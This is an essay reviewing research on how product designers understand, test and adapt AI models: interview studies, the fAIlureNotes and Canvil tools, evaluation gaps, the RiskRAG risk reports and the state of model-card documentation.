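Liao and colleagues also argue that designers should join responsible-AI work earlier and have more influence over it. Designers are trained to predict how people will react to a technology, and the researchers think this skill also helps in predicting harm. They suggest designers could do red teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model produce something harmful so that its developers can fix the problem.

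Designers can also reduce harm without changing the model, by dropping a risky idea, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, or giving users more control. AI ethics researchers often ask whether to build a technology at all. Liao and colleagues point out that designers have long dealt with how to build one when people's needs conflict. When a team starts from a finished model, someone also has to work out what it is good for, which is design work.

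The study supports part of this, since some participants turned a general list of harms into ones specific to their own design. But no engineers or ethics specialists did the same task, so the study cannot show that designers are better at it, and no participants did red teaming. If designers are good at working around a model's faults, the company could also end up keeping a product it ought to drop. Designers would therefore need a say in whether to build the product as well as how, which Liao and her coauthors also want.

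### The argument for large language models

The model in the study performed a single task. Liao and colleagues argue that designers have more reason to interrogate large, general-purpose models, whose abilities and suitable uses are much less certain. They cite GPT-3's documentation, which described the product as "a set of models that can understand and generate natural language", a description that doesn't help a designer decide what to build.

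Liao and Vaughan, who co-wrote the study, developed this argument a few months later in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023). They observe that even the inputs and outputs of a language model are hard to specify. The same model can summarize, translate, classify or write code, and its instructions change how it does each. Its makers cannot fully anticipate what it can do until they see it respond to particular inputs.

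A model's behaviour also changes. Providers update models, often without giving details, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. A document describing a model can therefore go out of date.

Providers often supply lists of uses and sample prompts with responses in place of the missing information. Liao and Vaughan warn that cherry-picked samples can mislead people, and ask who should choose them. Providers have an obvious interest in choosing good ones. Designers who can supply their own inputs depend less on the provider's selection.

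This is a good argument for letting designers query a model, but querying is less informative for some of the same reasons. A designer's findings can also go out of date after an update, and because answers vary randomly, one good answer proves little. If a prompt produces a bad answer one time in ten, a designer who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing no bad answers, and one who tries it ten times still has a 35% chance.

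Interactive explanations are also harder to get right. Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the reply may not describe how the model produced that answer. Liao and Vaughan reproduce an example from an early version of GPT-4. In one session, the model listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form in Portuguese is feminine. In another, it translated the word with the masculine noun and said it did so because the default is masculine. A designer who relied on either answer to predict future translations could easily be wrong.

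These examples are from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument about open-ended uses does not depend on the models being weak. A more capable model has more possible uses, so there are more uses that its documentation could omit.

### Testing a model against users' situations

*fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) was the first test of these ideas and appeared at the same conference as the interview study. It presents a tool for exploring the failures of object detectors, models that find and label things in photographs.

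A designer first describes a user, such as a tourist in Berlin, and then uploads or generates photographs that this person might take. Before running the model, the designer marks the objects the user would care about. The software compares these marks with the model's output and sorts the differences into objects the model mislabelled, missed or picked out unnecessarily. It also flags any object outside the categories the model learned. The designer can then group the failures on a canvas and write down how the product should respond to each group.

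This approach catches failures that matter to users but a standard accuracy test can miss. In preparatory interviews, one researcher imagined a tourist in a French café and gave the detector a picture of a croissant. The detector had no category for croissants, so it labelled the picture "cat".

Moore and colleagues evaluated the tool with eight designers and two product managers, seven of whom had designed AI products before. They asked participants to imagine an app that teaches foreign words by naming the objects in a user's photographs. In a one-hour session, each participant explored the same detector with the tool and with the detector's Hugging Face model card, in random order.

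All ten participants recorded design considerations with the tool, but none did with the model card. With the tool, they identified an average of 1.6 groups of failures and 1.4 ways for the product to recover.

The comparison favoured the tool because participants received a detailed walkthrough of it and because it gave them a canvas for grouping failures and writing notes, which the model card lacked. The paper concludes that nobody found patterns such as the model's trouble with rotated images while using the card, but this contradicts its own results, in which five participants described such patterns aloud. Moore and colleagues also claim that the tool led to better assessments of the model, but they did not have anyone score the quality of the notes.

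The Hugging Face page also let participants upload images and see the model's output, so the study compared two ways of querying a model and cannot show whether querying works better than reading. It does suggest that access alone leaves designers with a lot of work, because participants using the card spent 24% of that time in other programs, looking for images or editing them.

Access to a model can also lead to wrong guesses. When the detector failed on a cooking pot, one participant wondered whether reflections were to blame. He later said the new tool would probably have shown him that the model had no category for pots, and saved him from searching for less shiny ones. This is a small point in favour of combining live tests with explanations.

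Testing was slow with both. In half an hour, participants got through about five images with the tool and six with the card. That is enough to discover a problem but not to learn how common it is. The tool also relies on the designer marking a correct answer in advance. Moore and colleagues expect that it would need a different workflow for models that generate text or images, where many answers may be acceptable.

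### From understanding a model to adapting it

With language models, designers can also change the model's behaviour by writing instructions. Feng and colleagues call this "designerly adaptation" when it is part of designing a product. The 12 designers they interviewed in 2023 already had views on how their models should behave. One had seen a model in workplace software prompt the user for a riddle, which was wrong for people at work.

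Canvil, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, lets designers correct such behaviour themselves inside Figma, a widely used design program. It is a form with fields for the model's role, audience, main instructions, guardrails and examples. The software combines these into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to everything a user enters. Designers can test the result in the form or send it straight into a drawing of the interface.

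The researchers tried it with 17 designers in six groups. Each designer spent 40 minutes on a feature that suggests three-course meals from a list of ingredients, for users in at least two of three places: the western United States, Turkey and India. The groups then discussed their work.

Designers switched between changing the instructions and changing the interface. P8 could not get the level of detail right through instructions alone and added a box where users could ask for more or less. P4 kept rewriting the instructions until the recipes fit the screen. For the Turkish users, P12 told the model to leave out pork and alcohol and to suggest meals for before dawn and after dusk during Ramadan. (The participant numbers in this study refer to different people from those in the 2023 interviews.)

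P12's rule resembles the conditional designs in the earlier study, except that the condition is now an instruction to the model. The designer no longer needs a second model to detect which case applies, but has to find out whether the model follows the instruction. A few good menus would not be enough to show this, particularly for a religious restriction. P6 found that the responses differed every time and were hard to predict.

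Feng and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study does not show whether the designers produced better features, or understood the model better, than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. They treated Canvil as a probe, a working prototype meant to reveal how people might use such a tool, and argue that researchers should judge probes by what they learn from them. This is reasonable for exploring a new practice.

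Liao and her coauthors write that it would be irresponsible to assume a few rounds of tinkering give designers a comprehensive understanding of a model, and that products need formal evaluation before release. They compare designerly adaptation to a rough prototype, which is easy to change and useful for deciding what to build.

### When a team has results but cannot use them

The results of formal evaluation can be hard to act on. *Results-Actionability Gap* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, held between February and May 2025. They mostly used models through providers' APIs and could test them directly. They collected plenty of evidence about how their products performed but often could not use it to improve them, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

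It arises because a product contains more than a model. The product may also have a prompt, a retrieval system that finds documents for the model to use, and an interface. Suppose a summary leaves out an important warning. The retrieval system may not have fetched the page with the warning, the prompt may have asked for something too short, or the model may have missed the warning. Each cause needs a different fix, but the summary looks the same in all three cases.

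Liao and colleagues could not have seen this in 2023, because their participants had a single model with fixed behaviour. An interrogation tool for language-model products would need to let designers change one part while holding the rest constant, and see both what the model received and what it returned. Otherwise, designers may find many failures but have nothing specific to ask engineers to fix.

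*Results-Actionability Gap* argues that better metrics alone will not solve the problem. Many teams rely on "vibe checks", in which people try the product and judge informally whether its answers seem right. The paper treats these checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models and calls for teams to make them more systematic. Few of the people interviewed were designers, so the findings are better evidence about product teams in general than about what designers can do with test results.

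### Better documents

Some of the trouble in 2023 may have come from poor documentation, which can be improved. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *RiskRAG*. Their software finds risks reported for similar models and in a database of real AI incidents, then uses a language model to turn them into a report. The report organises the risks by use, puts the most important first and suggests ways to reduce them.

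The final study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for a media company, to describe photographs or write subtitles. Participants made a first choice from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, along with either the new reports or the risk sections of the ordinary model cards, and could change their minds. Everyone did this once with each kind of document, comparing different models each time.

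With the new reports, designers named more risks and gave better explanations of their choices, and both differences were statistically significant. Developers also proposed significantly more ways to reduce the risks, but designers did not. Of the 40 designers, 63% preferred the new format. Some others preferred ordinary text because it gave fuller explanations.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the reports made people more cautious, but the evidence for this is weaker. They link the caution to a larger drop in confidence with the new reports than with ordinary cards, a difference that was not significant in any of the three groups. About 28 of the 40 designers changed their choice after reading the new reports, compared with about 25 after reading the cards.

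The study also cannot show that anyone chose better, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations partly by counting the risks in them, and a report that lists more risks gives readers more to repeat.

A better-organised document about a model helped designers, so the results weaken any claim that they must query the model to benefit from information about it. A team can read such a document before it has access to the model, which matters for designers whose colleagues choose the technology early.

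The reports helped less with the problem that Liao and colleagues thought most important, applying general information to a particular product. In a preliminary study, 50 developers rated the new report's relevance to their use case at 4.27 out of 5, against 4.04 for the ordinary card, but the difference was not significant. The software also infers a model's risks from similar models without testing the model itself. It once warned that a model that could only read images might create misleading ones, a mistake a designer could have discovered with a single query.

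A designer can use a good report to learn what problems to look for, and a live test to check whether they occur in their own product. Rao and colleagues expect an interactive version to work better than their static one. Neither they nor Moore and colleagues compared a good document with live access, so it is unknown how much adding one to the other helps.

### Documentation today

Most published models have nothing like these reports. Rao and colleagues examined a snapshot of Hugging Face from July 2024, when the site hosted about 750,000 models. About 450,000 had a model card, and only 64,000 of those cards, or 14%, mentioned risks. Only 2,672 of the risk sections were distinct, and the other 96% were copies.

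Copying is sometimes harmless because a model adapted from another often inherits its weaknesses, and RiskRAG itself relies on this. But the copied text cannot cover problems that the adaptation introduced, and a team that picks the adapted model may need to know about them.

Popular models have better model cards. In the 2026 study of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models, most cards had some safety information, though much of it was too general to use. That does not show an improvement since 2024, because the two studies covered different models and counted different things.

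The largest developers still omit much of the information the designers asked for in 2023, especially about training data. They do state which uses they permit and prohibit, so a designer can usually find out whether they allow an idea, but has much less information for judging whether the model will do it well.
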